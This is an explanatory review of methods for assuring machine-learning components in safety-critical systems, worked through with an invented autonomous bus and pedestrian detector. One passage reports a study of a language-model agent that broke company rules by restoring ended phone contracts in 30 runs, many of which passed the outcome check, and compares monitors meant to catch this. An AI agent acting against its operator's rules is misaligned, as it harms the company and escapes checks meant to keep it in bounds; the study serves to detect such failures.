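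In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) applied the calculus to a neural network that classifies German traffic signs. They imagined the network as part of a system that drives on motorways and must hand control back to the driver at roadworks, so missing a construction sign could be dangerous. The network recognised 470 of the 480 images of construction signs in the test set, a recall of 98%.

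**The recall alone.** The formulas give

b = 470/482 = 0.975, d = 10/482 = 0.021, u = 2/482 = 0.004,

as in the paper. The 95% interval of the corresponding Beta distribution runs from 0.962 to 0.989. The paper prints 0.956 to 0.991, which is the 99% interval.

**Calibration.** A network is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Herd and Burton measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between reported probabilities and the truth. Over the 480 images, the squared differences add up to 2.148. Disbelief in the calibration is therefore 2.148/482 = 0.004, and uncertainty is again 2/482 = 0.004, which leaves a belief of 0.991. The paper reports an uncertainty of 0.0002, about a twentieth of what its formula gives, and a belief of 0.995.

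They then used this opinion to discount the first one, much as a person gives less weight to a report from a source they don't fully trust:

new belief = 0.991 × 0.975 = 0.967,
new disbelief = 0.991 × 0.021 = 0.021,
new uncertainty = the remaining 0.013.

The paper gives 0.971, 0.021 and 0.01. The recomputed 95% interval is about 0.943 to 0.992, compared with 0.94 to 0.994 in the paper, so the lower limit of 94% still holds after the corrections. The discounted opinion is as uncertain as one from a test with only about 155 images.

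**Data coverage.** Test images may lack some combinations of conditions, such as fog at night. Herd and Burton tried a range of assumed values for coverage instead of measuring it, and discounted again.

| Assumed share of combinations covered | Lower limit for recall, as printed | Lower limit, recomputed at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% or more | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.77 |

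They conclude that a cautious assessor should assume a recall of at most 94% instead of 98%. Even that figure requires coverage of at least 99.9%, and they call the top of their range unrealistically high.

The calibration step is hard to justify. Herd and Burton reason that poor calibration can cause misclassifications, but any that it caused in this test are already among the 10 misses. The 470 recognised signs count as recognised no matter how confident the network was. Although the step was meant to be cautious, it also raises the upper limit from 0.989 to 0.992, because discounting moves weight only towards uncertainty, never towards disbelief.

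Herd and Burton say that further studies must establish how well the discounted distribution captures the real statistical uncertainty. One check would be to collect new sets of signs under new conditions and count how often the recall falls inside the calculated interval. Until somebody does this, 94% is a cautious working figure, not a measured lower limit.

Other operations in subjective logic reduce uncertainty. Cumulative fusion adds up the evidence behind two independent opinions. Two tests with 470 hits and 10 misses each would count as one test with 940 hits and 20 misses, and uncertainty would fall from 0.004 to 0.002. If the second test reused the first one's images, cumulative fusion would count the same evidence twice. For dependent evidence, Herd and colleagues recommend averaging fusion, which would leave the uncertainty at 0.004 in this example.

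The calculus can also follow the structure of a safety contract. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, ask for three opinions: whether the contract's assumptions hold, whether the component meets its guarantees if they do, and whether the system stays safe if they don't. In ordinary probabilities, suppose that the assessors of the bus are 95% confident in the assumptions, 98% confident in the guarantee when they hold, and 60% confident that the bus would otherwise notice and stop. Their overall confidence is then

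0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.961.

### Bayesian networks, Dempster-Shafer theory and Certus

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts depend directly on which others. For each fact, the user supplies a table of its probabilities given each combination of the facts it depends on. Software then calculates how observing one fact changes the probabilities of the others. Littlewood and Wright's model is a Bayesian network, and a shared source of doubt appears in it as a fact with arrows to both legs of the argument.

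Bloomfield and Rushby give a small example about software testing. The specification is correct with a probability of 99%. The program is correct with a probability of 99% if the specification is, and 50% if it isn't. For the oracle, the figures are 95% and 2%. The last table gives the chance that the program passes its tests:

| | Oracle correct | Oracle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program correct | 100% | 50% |
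| Program wrong | 5% | 30% |

With these inputs, a wrong program passes the test about 14% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby report 33%, which cannot follow from their table because the table never gives a wrong program more than a 30% chance of passing. A program that fails the test would still have about a 68% chance of being correct. The test is therefore a poor one, and the network helps trace the problem to the oracle.

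The figures are invented, as Bloomfield and Rushby say. In a real case, the assessors would have to find all of them, and the number of figures grows quickly. Littlewood and Wright's network has only six facts, yet it needs 12 parameters even for just the outcome in which both legs succeed. A program also can't derive such a network from the diagram of an assurance case, because the diagram doesn't show which doubts are connected.

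Dempster-Shafer theory lets people assign weight to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. An assessor might put 0.7 on "the detector meets its target", 0.1 on "it does not", and leave 0.2 on "either". Belief in the claim that the detector meets its target is 0.7, and the claim's plausibility, which adds the undecided weight, is 0.9.

The original rule for combining two sources assumes that they are independent, discards the combinations that contradict each other and scales up the rest. This can give odd results. Suppose two engineers investigate why the bus failed to detect somebody. The first puts 99% on fog and 1% on a dirty lens. The second puts 99% on a software fault and 1% on a dirty lens. The lens is the only cause that both allow, so the rule makes it certain, although both engineers thought it very unlikely. Herd and Burton cite Audun Jøsang, the inventor of subjective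 logic, who argues that the rule is meant for opinions that exclude some answers and gives correct results when used that way. Users therefore have to decide what kind of opinions they have before they choose between this rule and the many alternatives that researchers have proposed.

A third method, Certus, lets people express belief in words. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, compare it with one method of each of the other two types. The methods ask for different judgements:

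| Method | For each piece of evidence | For each step of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | One probability | Whether the parent claim needs all its supporting claims or just one, the weight of each, and an allowance for anything they leave out |
| Dempster-Shafer | A decision and a confidence in that decision, each on a five-point scale | How the supporting claims combine, two values for each of them, and two for all of them together |
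| Certus | Usually one of nine levels, from "reject" to "certain" | A rule, such as "take the lowest level among the supporting claims" |

The Bayesian network in this table is simpler than Littlewood and Wright's. It copies the structure of the argument, and the user doesn't have to specify most of the probability tables, but it has no obvious way to represent a doubt shared by two legs.

### Counterexamples and replies

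Many of these methods are meant to calculate the belief in a claim so that the claim can be accepted if the result is above a threshold (Nešić et al., 2021). It is therefore important that the calculated belief is never badly wrong.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 proposed methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. Most proposers had offered a single example with a plausible result, but no experiment or historical study. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the methods.

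In one example, a system is safe if its developers have eliminated two hazards and the list of hazards is complete. The method gave 89.5% confidence in safety when confidence in the list was 85%, and still gave 86.4% when confidence in the list was only 0.01%. An assessor who required 85% confidence in safety would therefore accept a system whose developers had almost certainly missed a hazard.

Other counterexamples show problems with averaging. One very weak claim among 20 barely changes the mean. The way an author divides the argument can also change the average. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether a critical system may enter service.

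Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the trouble comes from applying numbers to bad arguments. In their approach, assessors first check the logic and look for reasons to doubt it, so they would reject an argument with a hopeless hazard list before calculating anything. Their own formula also gives low confidence to such an argument. It multiplies the 90% confidence in the rest of the argument by the confidence in the list, which gives 76.5% for a list at 85% and 0.009% for a list at 0.01%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example with ten claims contrived, because ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one.

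The reply works for claims that nobody would accept, but less well for those that seem true and have weak support. Suppose an argument needs 20 claims, with 99% confidence in 19 of them and 80% in the last. The assessors may well accept all 20 as true, and the average is 98%. But confidence in all 20 together cannot exceed the 80% for the weakest. Multiplying the confidences gives 66%, and summing the doubts gives a lower bound of 61%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping the product and the sum of doubts as a supplement that can reveal weak claims, and an assessor who uses averages should take that advice.

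The 2026 work on compositional semantics by Herd and colleagues sets out a version of subjective logic in which every link in the argument needs its own justification. The user justifies a link by giving two opinions, one on how far to believe the conclusion if the supporting claim is true and one on how far to believe it if the claim is false. The user also states whether several claims must all hold, whether any one is enough, or whether they are separate evidence for the same thing. In a small example where each link has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05, belief in the top claim is only 0.86 even with perfect evidence.

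This could deal with the hazard list. If the assessor states that the system is unsafe whenever the list is incomplete, low confidence in the list leads to low confidence in safety. But Herd and colleagues did not try their method on Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, and they chose the opinions on the links for illustration. They also admit that their rules for combining evidence assume independence, which often fails when several metrics use the same dataset or network. In evaluations of learned components, the metrics usually do.

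Neither reply provides the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for, which would require collecting many claims, each with its calculated confidence, and checking how many turned out to be true. For claims about rare accidents, this check could take decades.

### How much work the methods take

Practitioners also worry about the effort. Diemert and Weber estimated it by modeling an argument as a tree. They based the tree's size on six published arguments with 261 to 503 nodes, and settled on a typical argument of about 350 nodes, including 132 pieces of evidence. They assumed that each decision about a piece of evidence takes five minutes, that each decision about a step takes 30 seconds, and that default settings suffice for four out of five steps.

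| Method | Estimated effort | Of which judging the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Certus | 13 hours | 11 hours |
| Bayesian network | 14 hours | 11 hours |
| Dempster-Shafer | 26 hours | 22 hours |

These hours are in addition to the time spent writing the argument. Without the defaults, the Bayesian network would take 18 hours and Dempster-Shafer 34. For Certus, the paper reports 270 hours, but its formula gives about 94.

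The comparison is less informative than it looks. Diemert and Weber, who developed Certus, acknowledge that they chose the times by intuition. Dempster-Shafer appears to take twice as long mainly because they allowed five minutes for the decision about each piece of evidence and another five for the confidence in it. If an assessor settled both in the same five minutes, the total would be 15 hours.

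For all three methods, most of the time goes into judging the evidence, which a careful reviewer would have to do even without any calculation. Five minutes may be enough to confirm that somebody approved a document, but not to decide whether 3,000 street trials were independent and correctly labelled. If each piece of evidence took an hour, the estimate for Certus would rise from 13 hours to 134.

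## Writing the argument and looking for its weak points

Even if assessors don't put a number on their confidence, they need a written argument, and someone other than its writer should look for flaws in it. Developers in several industries have written their arguments with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York.

### AMLAS, from scoping to deployment

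Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe the current form of AMLAS in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Its six stages run alongside development, and developers go back to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem.

| Stage | What the team does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out what the component does, where, and which safety requirements it must meet | Descriptions of the system, surroundings and component, and the component's safety requirements |
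| 2. Requirements | Translates these into measurable performance and robustness | Requirements for the model, and results of checking them |
| 3. Data | Decides what the data must be like, then collects and checks them | Separate data for development, internal tests and verification, with reasons for the choice |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and picks one | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results |
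| 5. Verification | Tests the model on unseen data, and may also prove some of its properties | Verification results, and a justification of the data |
| 6. Deployment | Checks the model on the real hardware and plans how to monitor it | A log of assumptions, a report on the hardware and results of integration tests |

Each stage also has a GSN template for its part of the argument. The team fills in the blanks with its own documents, and the completed templates form the component's safety case.

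Paterson and colleagues use a detector of stop signs on British roads as their example. The first stage sets three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The second stage turns these into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which must hold across a list of conditions, such as four levels of rain and four of fog. In the third stage, the team finds that its images come from Germany and removes the signs that Britain doesn't use. In the sixth, the team repeats the verification because the vehicle's computer stores the network's weights less precisely than the developers' computers do.

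Replacing three requirements with one score is a weak point in the argument. Average precision is the area under a curve of precision against recall. A detector that finds the sign in 92% of frames and never raises a false alarm would score about 0.92 and pass the 0.90 threshold, although the first requirement is 95%. Paterson and colleagues do say that developers must show that the threshold secures all three requirements, but 0.90 is too low to do so.

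The template for the verification stage has a box where the team must justify its choice of methods. In other boxes, the team must address whether the test data are sufficient, whether the test platform resembles the real one, and whether verification was independent of development. Paterson and colleagues do not explain what makes a justification of the methods good. The four questions from Burton and colleagues, about faults, relevance, representativeness and extrapolation, can fill this gap, because the answers show where one technique makes up for the weakness of another.

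AMLAS recommends collecting verification data with the aim of making the model fail, and including more difficult cases than occur in real use. This helps to find faults, but the bus's developers would also need representative data to support their claim of 1 in 1,000.

AMLAS mainly covers components that learn from labelled examples and doesn't cover large language models. Researchers have applied it to an emergency braking system for pedestrians, a wildfire alert system and a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. These cases suggest that teams can follow the method, but they don't establish that it leads to safer systems. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well the method works.

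### The six claim points for the bus

The pattern that Burton and colleagues published in 2019 has six assurance claim points. For the invented bus, the author would have to justify the following:

1. Operating assumptions: the route, the weather and the rest of the bus are as the safety contract assumes.
2. Performance targets: the bus is safe enough if the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians.
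3. Training process: this type of network, trained in this way, can reach the target.
4. Training data: the training images are good enough for the network to learn the task.
5. Test data: the recorded encounters are good enough to support the claim about misses.
6. Performance evidence: the results on those encounters are good enough to support it.

Good test data don't guarantee good performance evidence, since testers could take excellent recordings and then count images instead of encounters. For the test data, the operator might write:

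- Claim: The 2,995 recorded encounters would expose a detector that misses too many people, and they resemble the encounters the bus will have in service.
- Evidence: The operator recorded them over a full year, on the bus's own route and with its own camera. The developers never saw them. A second firm checked the labels.
- Assumption: Next year's pedestrians will look and behave much like this year's.
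- Remaining doubt: Only about 150 of the encounters took place at night in the rain. They cannot rule out a miss rate of nearly 2% in those conditions.

And for the performance evidence:

- Claim: The detector missed nobody in these encounters, which is good evidence that it will miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in service.
- Evidence: Each trial tested the contract's own guarantee, that the detector reports the person in three successive images before the bus is 10 metres away. A detector that misses 1 in 1,000 people or more would get through all the trials at most 5% of the time.
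- Assumption: The trials are independent, and the labels don't hide any misses.
- Remaining doubt: Something that nobody has thought of, and that didn't happen during the trials, may cause misses in service.

The operator could settle the doubt about rainy nights by running more trials on them. The last doubt is harder to settle. An author who wants the bus on the road may also not look very hard for other doubts.

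### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of an assurance case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason a claim may be false, such as a report that the bus failed to detect somebody last week. An undermining defeater is a reason evidence may be unreliable, such as careless labelling. An undercutting defeater is a reason a conclusion may not follow even if the premises are true.

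Developers can search more systematically by examining context, evidence and inference one at a time. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) collected defeaters from six safety arguments, including some of their own about small drones. Several of these defeaters also apply to the bus.

Doubts about the context:

- People ride electric scooters along the route, but the description of the operating domain doesn't mention them.
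- Staff clean the lens less often than the contract assumes.
- Somebody has set the visibility sensor wrongly, so the bus keeps running in fog.

Doubts about the evidence:

- Some of the test images reached the developers.
- The testers used a different version of the network from the one on the bus.
- The camera has aged since the tests.

Doubts about the inference:

- The argument assumes that a good result per image means a good result per encounter.
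- It concludes from a dry summer that the detector works all year. A similar drone argument infers from two one-minute flights that the battery will last for eight minutes.
- It treats the absence of known faults as proof that there are none.

Lists of fallacies can also lead to poor objections. Gohar and colleagues illustrate the gambler's fallacy with the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. But if those flights were independent and typical, they are evidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. A better objection is that a 3% failure rate may be far too high for the drone to be considered safe.

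Developers should also look for counter-evidence, meaning results that would be surprising if the claim were true. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out the approach Bloomfield and Rushby use, suggests writing a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. For the bus, its author would try to show that the detector misses more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians. The author could search the logs for times when staff had to brake, or test the detector on people whose legs are out of sight. In their experiment with masked legs, Burton and colleagues looked for counter-evidence to the claim that ordinary test data would reveal such faults.

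Reviewers are more likely to find problems if finding them is their job. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the software company BlackBerry QNX describes asking engineers to argue that its system is unsafe, so that their confirmation bias helps them find problems. Ordinary reviews are often shallower. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), reviewers who have to extract the argument from a long document may mainly check its presentation. *Assurance 2.0* adds that outside reviewers usually get involved late and only occasionally. Anyone trying to refute the bus's case should therefore start early and have access to the recordings, because a diagram won't show that the labels are wrong.

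Somebody also has to record the results of the search. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for such records. A card for the doubt about labels would state who raised it and how, which version of the system and which part of the argument it affects, and why it matters. It would also state what people did about it, what risk remains and what would reopen the question. The cards should also preserve rejected objections, so that later reviewers can see the reasons for rejecting them. So far there are two case studies, but no study of whether the cards help users.

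### Eliminative argumentation

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein base confidence in a claim on removing doubts about it, a method now known as eliminative argumentation. The writer of the argument states a claim, lists the reasons it could be false, and gives evidence against each one. The writer then asks how that evidence, or the reasoning from it, could be wrong, and answers those doubts too.

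For the bus, one branch could begin with a doubt about whether the detector finds people whose legs are out of sight. The developers test it on 1,000 images of such people, and it does as well as on fully visible ones. A reviewer objects that the labelers may have missed the same people as the detector, so the developers have a second firm label the images again. A branch can end when its conclusion adds nothing to its premises. Otherwise, people have to agree that the remaining doubt is too small to pursue.

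*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt". Authors who have listed five doubts and removed three can report the result as 3|5, read as "three out of five". Some researchers call this a Baconian probability, but it doesn't mean the claim has a 60% probability of being true.

One reason is that doubts differ in size. Suppose one of the five has a 20% chance of making the claim false, and the other four have a 0.1% chance each. Removing any three gives 3|5, but removing three small ones leaves a total doubt of up to 20.1%, while removing the large one and two small ones leaves at most 0.2%.

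The count also depends on how people write the list. If the author splits one of the removed doubts into six, 3|5 becomes 8|10 without more work. If a reviewer discovers a sixth doubt, 3|5 becomes 3|6, although the bus has not changed and people know more about it. Even 5|5 does not account for doubts that nobody has listed. The count is useful mainly for tracking progress through a fixed list.

People disagree about whether resolving a doubt should leave them more confident than they were before anyone raised it. Diemert and colleagues describe one view on which the argument returns to its earlier state, and another on which finding and resolving a problem adds confidence. Either can be right, depending on whether the assessors had already allowed for the doubt. If they were 90% confident in the bus's detector, and 5 percentage points of their remaining doubt were about bad labels, a convincing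 check of the labels should bring them close to 95%. If they had never considered the labels, they were overconfident, and the check only restores their 90%.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that in Assurance 2.0, a case is incomplete until the team has either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

### Which doubts people can measure

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* adapts four levels of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. Applied to the bus, they look like this:

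| Level | Example | What assessors can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chance | Will the detector miss the next pedestrian, if its miss rate is known? | Calculate the probability |
| 2. Limited sample | Which miss rates are consistent with no miss in 2,995 trials? | Calculate a statistical bound |
| 3. Incomplete or unsuitable evidence | Do the trials cover enough kinds of situation, and do they measure the right property? | Estimate a subjective probability and look for more evidence |
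| 4. Incomplete understanding | Do the developers know which features of people and streets matter? | Judge, and at best rank the possibilities |

More data of the same kind reduce only the uncertainty at level 2. Ten times as many trials without a miss would lower the bound tenfold, but if none of them included an electric scooter, the developers would learn nothing about scooters. A precise bound can also mislead readers, who may take it as a measure of all the uncertainty.

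The study also grades how severe the uncertainty is. It is mild if people know enough to make a precise judgement, severe if they can make only a partial one, and ignorance if they can make none. One example is the lack of a complete description of what a pedestrian is, which is a level 4 doubt and may be severe. Another is a check meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Developers can measure how well it works on inputs they have chosen, but the result may not apply to truly unfamiliar inputs because these are rare and hard to define.

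Doubts at level 4 often call for changes to the system or its requirements. The study suggests that the detector could look for any obstacle, so developers would no longer need a full definition of a pedestrian. On the bus this would probably cause more false alarms, for example when a plastic bag blows across the road, but testers can count false alarms. The study also suggests restricting where the system operates and continuing to collect observations after release. It doesn't test whether different assessors would assign a doubt to the same level.

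### Does confidence need its own argument?

Hawkins and colleagues keep the reasons for believing a safety argument in separate confidence arguments. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) retains that separation and proposes another argument, about operation, which is also separate from the main argument but linked to it.

In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) consider a special confidence argument unnecessary. In their approach, every step has premises, a conclusion and a written justification for the reasoning. Readers who have good grounds for confidence in each premise and justification also have grounds for confidence in the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe a similar arrangement in Assurance 2.0, where most steps include a side-claim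 within the main argument.

McGeorge and Glomsrud, of the Norwegian certification company DNV, use contracts to divide the case into modules. For the bus, one module would argue that the camera detector meets its guarantee if visibility is good enough. Another would argue that the visibility sensor stops the bus in fog, and a third would connect the two by showing that the sensor's limit is at least as strict as the camera's assumption. The operator could then replace the sensor without changing the camera's module, provided that module's assumption still held.

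Much of the content would be the same either way. The operator has to explain why the labels can be trusted, whether in a justification, a side-claim or a separate argument. McGeorge and Glomsrud keep their justifications short by citing established methods instead of describing them. That should work well for something like the strength of a steel plate, but less well for a learned component, because engineers have not agreed which tests are enough. The justification may then run to many pages, and including them all in the main argument would make it hard to follow.

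Checking every step is also not quite enough for a long argument. Ten steps with a doubt of 1% each may leave only 90% confidence in the conclusion, as calculated earlier. Someone has to review the whole argument for doubts that several steps share, such as doubts about the labels. Writing a separate confidence argument for each claim point doesn't guarantee such a review if different people write them.

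AMLAS is a compromise, with boxes for justifications in its templates, but Paterson and colleagues leave out the longer confidence arguments to keep the diagrams clear. This seems sensible for the bus, where a sentence in the main argument could refer to a separate document about the tests. The choice remains a matter of experience and taste, because neither side has shown in an experiment that its format helps readers find more errors.

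### What practitioners do, and the evidence on bias

Diemert and colleagues invited 29 people from their professional networks and interviewed 19 of them. The participants had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance, and nine had worked on assurance cases for road vehicles. One researcher conducted all the interviews, and two analysts independently sorted the answers into categories. The analysts agreed on 57% of the detailed categories before discussing them and 97% afterwards.

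| Method | Participants who reported using it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Systematic examination of each reasoning step | 5 |
| Numerical confidence methods on a real system | 2 |

Thirteen participants viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Seventeen said assessing confidence had helped their projects, but only six had used the results to support a decision to deploy a system. The most common obstacles were the extra work (mentioned by 13) and inadequate guidance (12).

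These figures come from 19 people whom the researchers could reach, and who may not be typical of the profession. The questions were mostly open, so the table may also leave out methods that participants used but did not think to mention.

The evidence that confirmation bias harms safety cases is mostly indirect. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, reports that software testers tend to run more tests that confirm the expected behaviour than tests that could reveal failures, and that this bias increases the number of defects in finished software. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice, along with assurance after the fact and safety cases that are merely paperwork. People who write safety cases plausibly behave like software testers, but no controlled experiment seems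 to have tested this.

The most striking evidence for the value of searching for defeaters comes from one interview participant, whose organisation had written a safety case for each release of its product. When it searched for defeaters for the first time, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, about 12 of them hard to fix. This suggests the earlier safety cases had missed a lot, but it doesn't show how many of the problems another ordinary review would have found.

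Researchers could test this by planting ten errors in a safety case, asking one group to review it and another to refute it, and counting how many each group finds. The operator of the bus could also plant errors to test its own reviewers. If they found only four of the ten, they would probably have missed many of the real errors too.

Participants who used defeaters generally found them valuable, but some pointed out that an author can reword ordinary claims as doubts and then resolve them, which makes a case look stronger than it is. The participants also had no clear rule for when to stop searching for defeaters, whereas some established safety analysis methods have criteria for when the analysis is complete.

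## Choosing the set of techniques and deciding that it is enough

Developers choosing evaluation techniques have to decide when to stop, because there is always another test they could run. *Selecting V&V technology combinations* (Strooper and Wojcicki, 2007) says that projects usually pick their mix of verification techniques ad hoc, and that people know little about which mixes are worth their cost. For concurrent Java components, the paper works backwards from the possible failures to a combination of inspection, static analysis and testing. Developers of learned components can also start from possible failures, although their list will be less complete.

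### From doubts to techniques

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. List the doubts that would change the decision to release the system.
2. Beside each doubt, write the technique that could settle it and the assumption on which the result depends.
3. Remove techniques that only repeat one another.
4. Add the cheapest technique that settles a doubt that is still open, and check the list again.
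5. Stop when the remaining doubts are tolerable, given the harm that would follow if they proved right. If no affordable technique gets that far, change the system.

A doubt belongs on the list if a bad answer would stop the operator from running the example bus. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of the bus's encounters involves somebody in a carnival costume. Missing all of these people would add only 1 in 100,000 to the detector's miss rate. If the bus has a separate lidar stop, the camera may miss 1 in 1,000, so the operator can leave carnival costumes off the list. Without a lidar, the limit is 1 in 1,000,000, and the costumes alone would add ten times that. This arithmetic covers only the average miss rate. The operator should still refuse to release a detector that misses all wheelchair users, however few they are.

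For the bus with a separate lidar stop, the list might look like this:

| Doubt | Technique that could settle it | The result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses more than 1 in 1,000 people | 2,995 recorded encounters without a miss | Independent trials that resemble encounters in service |
| It misses far more people on rainy nights | Extra trials on rainy nights | The usual range of people, clothes and street lighting |
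| It misses people whose legs are out of sight | Matched images with hidden and visible legs | Real obstructions and similar distances |
| The labels hide misses | A second firm labels a sample without seeing the first labels | The two firms not overlooking the same people |
| The lidar fails on the same people as the camera | Staged trials of both sensors together | Dummies that reflect light and laser pulses as people do |
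| The network on the bus behaves differently from the one in the tests | Running some recordings on the bus's own computer | A sample that includes narrow successes |

Neuron coverage and robustness proofs don't appear in the table, because neither would settle any of these doubts. Developers who already have a tool for one of them may still run it, but they shouldn't count the result towards the case.

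### Finding techniques that repeat one another

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, offers a way to check whether techniques duplicate each other. Huang applied four methods to the same 456 recorded runs, in which a language-model agent helped simulated customers of a telephone company. The benchmark's check looked only at the outcome. A rule checker compared each run with 19 of the company's rules. A support checker looked for purchases and claims of success that the agent's own readings did not justify. Finally, Huang trained a monitor to predict which runs would fail the outcome check.

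| Method, in the order Huang added them | Total runs flagged so far | Runs that only this method flags |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | 231 | 7 |
| Rule checker | 391 | 95 |
| Support checker | 401 | 5 |
| Trained monitor | 407 | 6 |

Unlike the running total, the last column doesn't depend on the order, and it strongly supports using the rule checker. In 30 runs, for example, the agent broke the rules by restoring a phone line after reading that its contract had ended, and the outcome check passed 22 of those runs.

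The case for the monitor is weak. It disagreed with the outcome check on 20% of runs, compared with about 50% if the two had flagged runs independently, and it caught none of the 30 forbidden restorations. Huang trained the monitor to predict the outcome check's result, and the six runs that only the monitor flagged had all passed that check. By that standard, they are false alarms rather than newly discovered failures. Huang's general rule is to count two sources with the same labels as one.

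Huang used simplified versions of the methods, so these figures are weak evidence of how good each kind of method can be. No method flagged the remaining 49 runs, but Huang does not treat this as proof of good behaviour, since each method can find only the kinds of failure it is designed to detect.

A technique can be worth keeping even if it finds few new failures. Suppose the bus passes trials on the street and separate trials on a closed track, with different labellers. The track trials may reveal nothing new but still raise confidence, because they could have contradicted the street trials. A second neural network trained on the same labels as the detector would be very unlikely to contradict them, so its agreement would add little confidence.

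Huang proposes adding a method when it covers a new kind of requirement or a new set of situations, strengthens an existing claim, or uncovers unwritten requirements. One addition to the telephone system was a gate that blocks forbidden restorations before they happen. It flagged no new runs, but installing it replaces a count of violations with a guarantee that the agent cannot break that rule, provided every restoration goes through the gate.

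### The bus with and without its lidar

**Separate lidar stop.** The operator records 2,995 representative encounters in about 300 hours. Only about 150 are on rainy nights, too few to rule out a serious weakness. The operator therefore decides in advance that the miss rate on rainy nights must be below 1 in 200. Showing this takes 598 rainy-night encounters without a miss, or 448 more. If the bus still meets 10 people an hour, collecting them takes about 45 more hours of driving on rainy nights. The operator completes the set of techniques by relabelling a sample and staging trials of both sensors.

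These trials give the operator 95% confidence in the claim, and whether that is enough depends on what happens if the claim is false. Suppose the camera really misses 1 person in 50. The lidar would catch nearly all of them, and its log would record a camera miss about every five hours. Both sensors would miss the same person only about once in 5,000 hours, and an operator who reads the log could withdraw the bus long before then. Without a lidar, the same mistake would cause a dangerous miss about every five hours.

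**Both sensors can fail in fog.** Suppose the camera misses 1 in 1,000 people and, as in the earlier example, a tenth of these misses happen in fog, where the lidar often fails too. The bus then misses about 10 people in 1,000,000 instead of 1, and 9 of the 10 are in fog. The operator could look for a camera detector that misses only 1 in 10,000 and test it in 27,000 more encounters. Keeping the bus out of fog with a visibility sensor would require far fewer tests. The sensor would have to stop the bus in about 99 of every 100 encounters in fog, and 299 tests in a fog chamber without a failure would support that claim with 95% confidence. Like Huang's gate, the sensor prevents the situation in which the detector's faults matter most, but it doesn't reveal new ones.

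Evidence about joint failure is still the priority, because fog may not be the only common cause. A dark coat can blend into a hedge and also absorb laser pulses, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that redundant components may share software, calibration, communication or power. To show from ordinary driving that the lidar fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the camera's misses, the operator would need 2,995 camera misses in which the lidar found the person. At one camera miss per 1,000 encounters, that takes about 3 million encounters, which is the number the lidar was supposed to make unnecessary. The operator therefore has to stage situations in which the camera is likely to fail, and argue from the physics of the two sensors that no other common cause is likely. The same applies to the bus with a supposedly separate lidar stop.

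Experiments with neural networks give little reason to take independence for granted. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained networks on the same image-classification task but varied their data, design and starting weights. Even the errors of the most diverse networks had a correlation of about 0.60. If two detectors each miss a share p of people and their errors have a correlation ρ, both miss the same person with probability

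p² + ρp(1 − p).

If p is 1 in 1,000 and failures are independent, the probability of joint failure is 1 in 1,000,000. A correlation of 0.60 raises it to about 600 in 1,000,000, and a correlation of only 0.009 makes joint failures ten times as common as they would be under independence. The experiments used small images of characters and everyday objects, so 0.60 is not an estimate for a camera and a lidar. When Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, the correlation fell, but not enough to achieve the full saving in test data.

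Without lidar, the camera must miss no more than 1 in 1,000,000 people, which takes 3 million encounters to show. A second network using the same camera images would probably miss many of the same people. Other evidence could help only if it left the assessors almost certain, and nobody has such evidence for a pedestrian detector.

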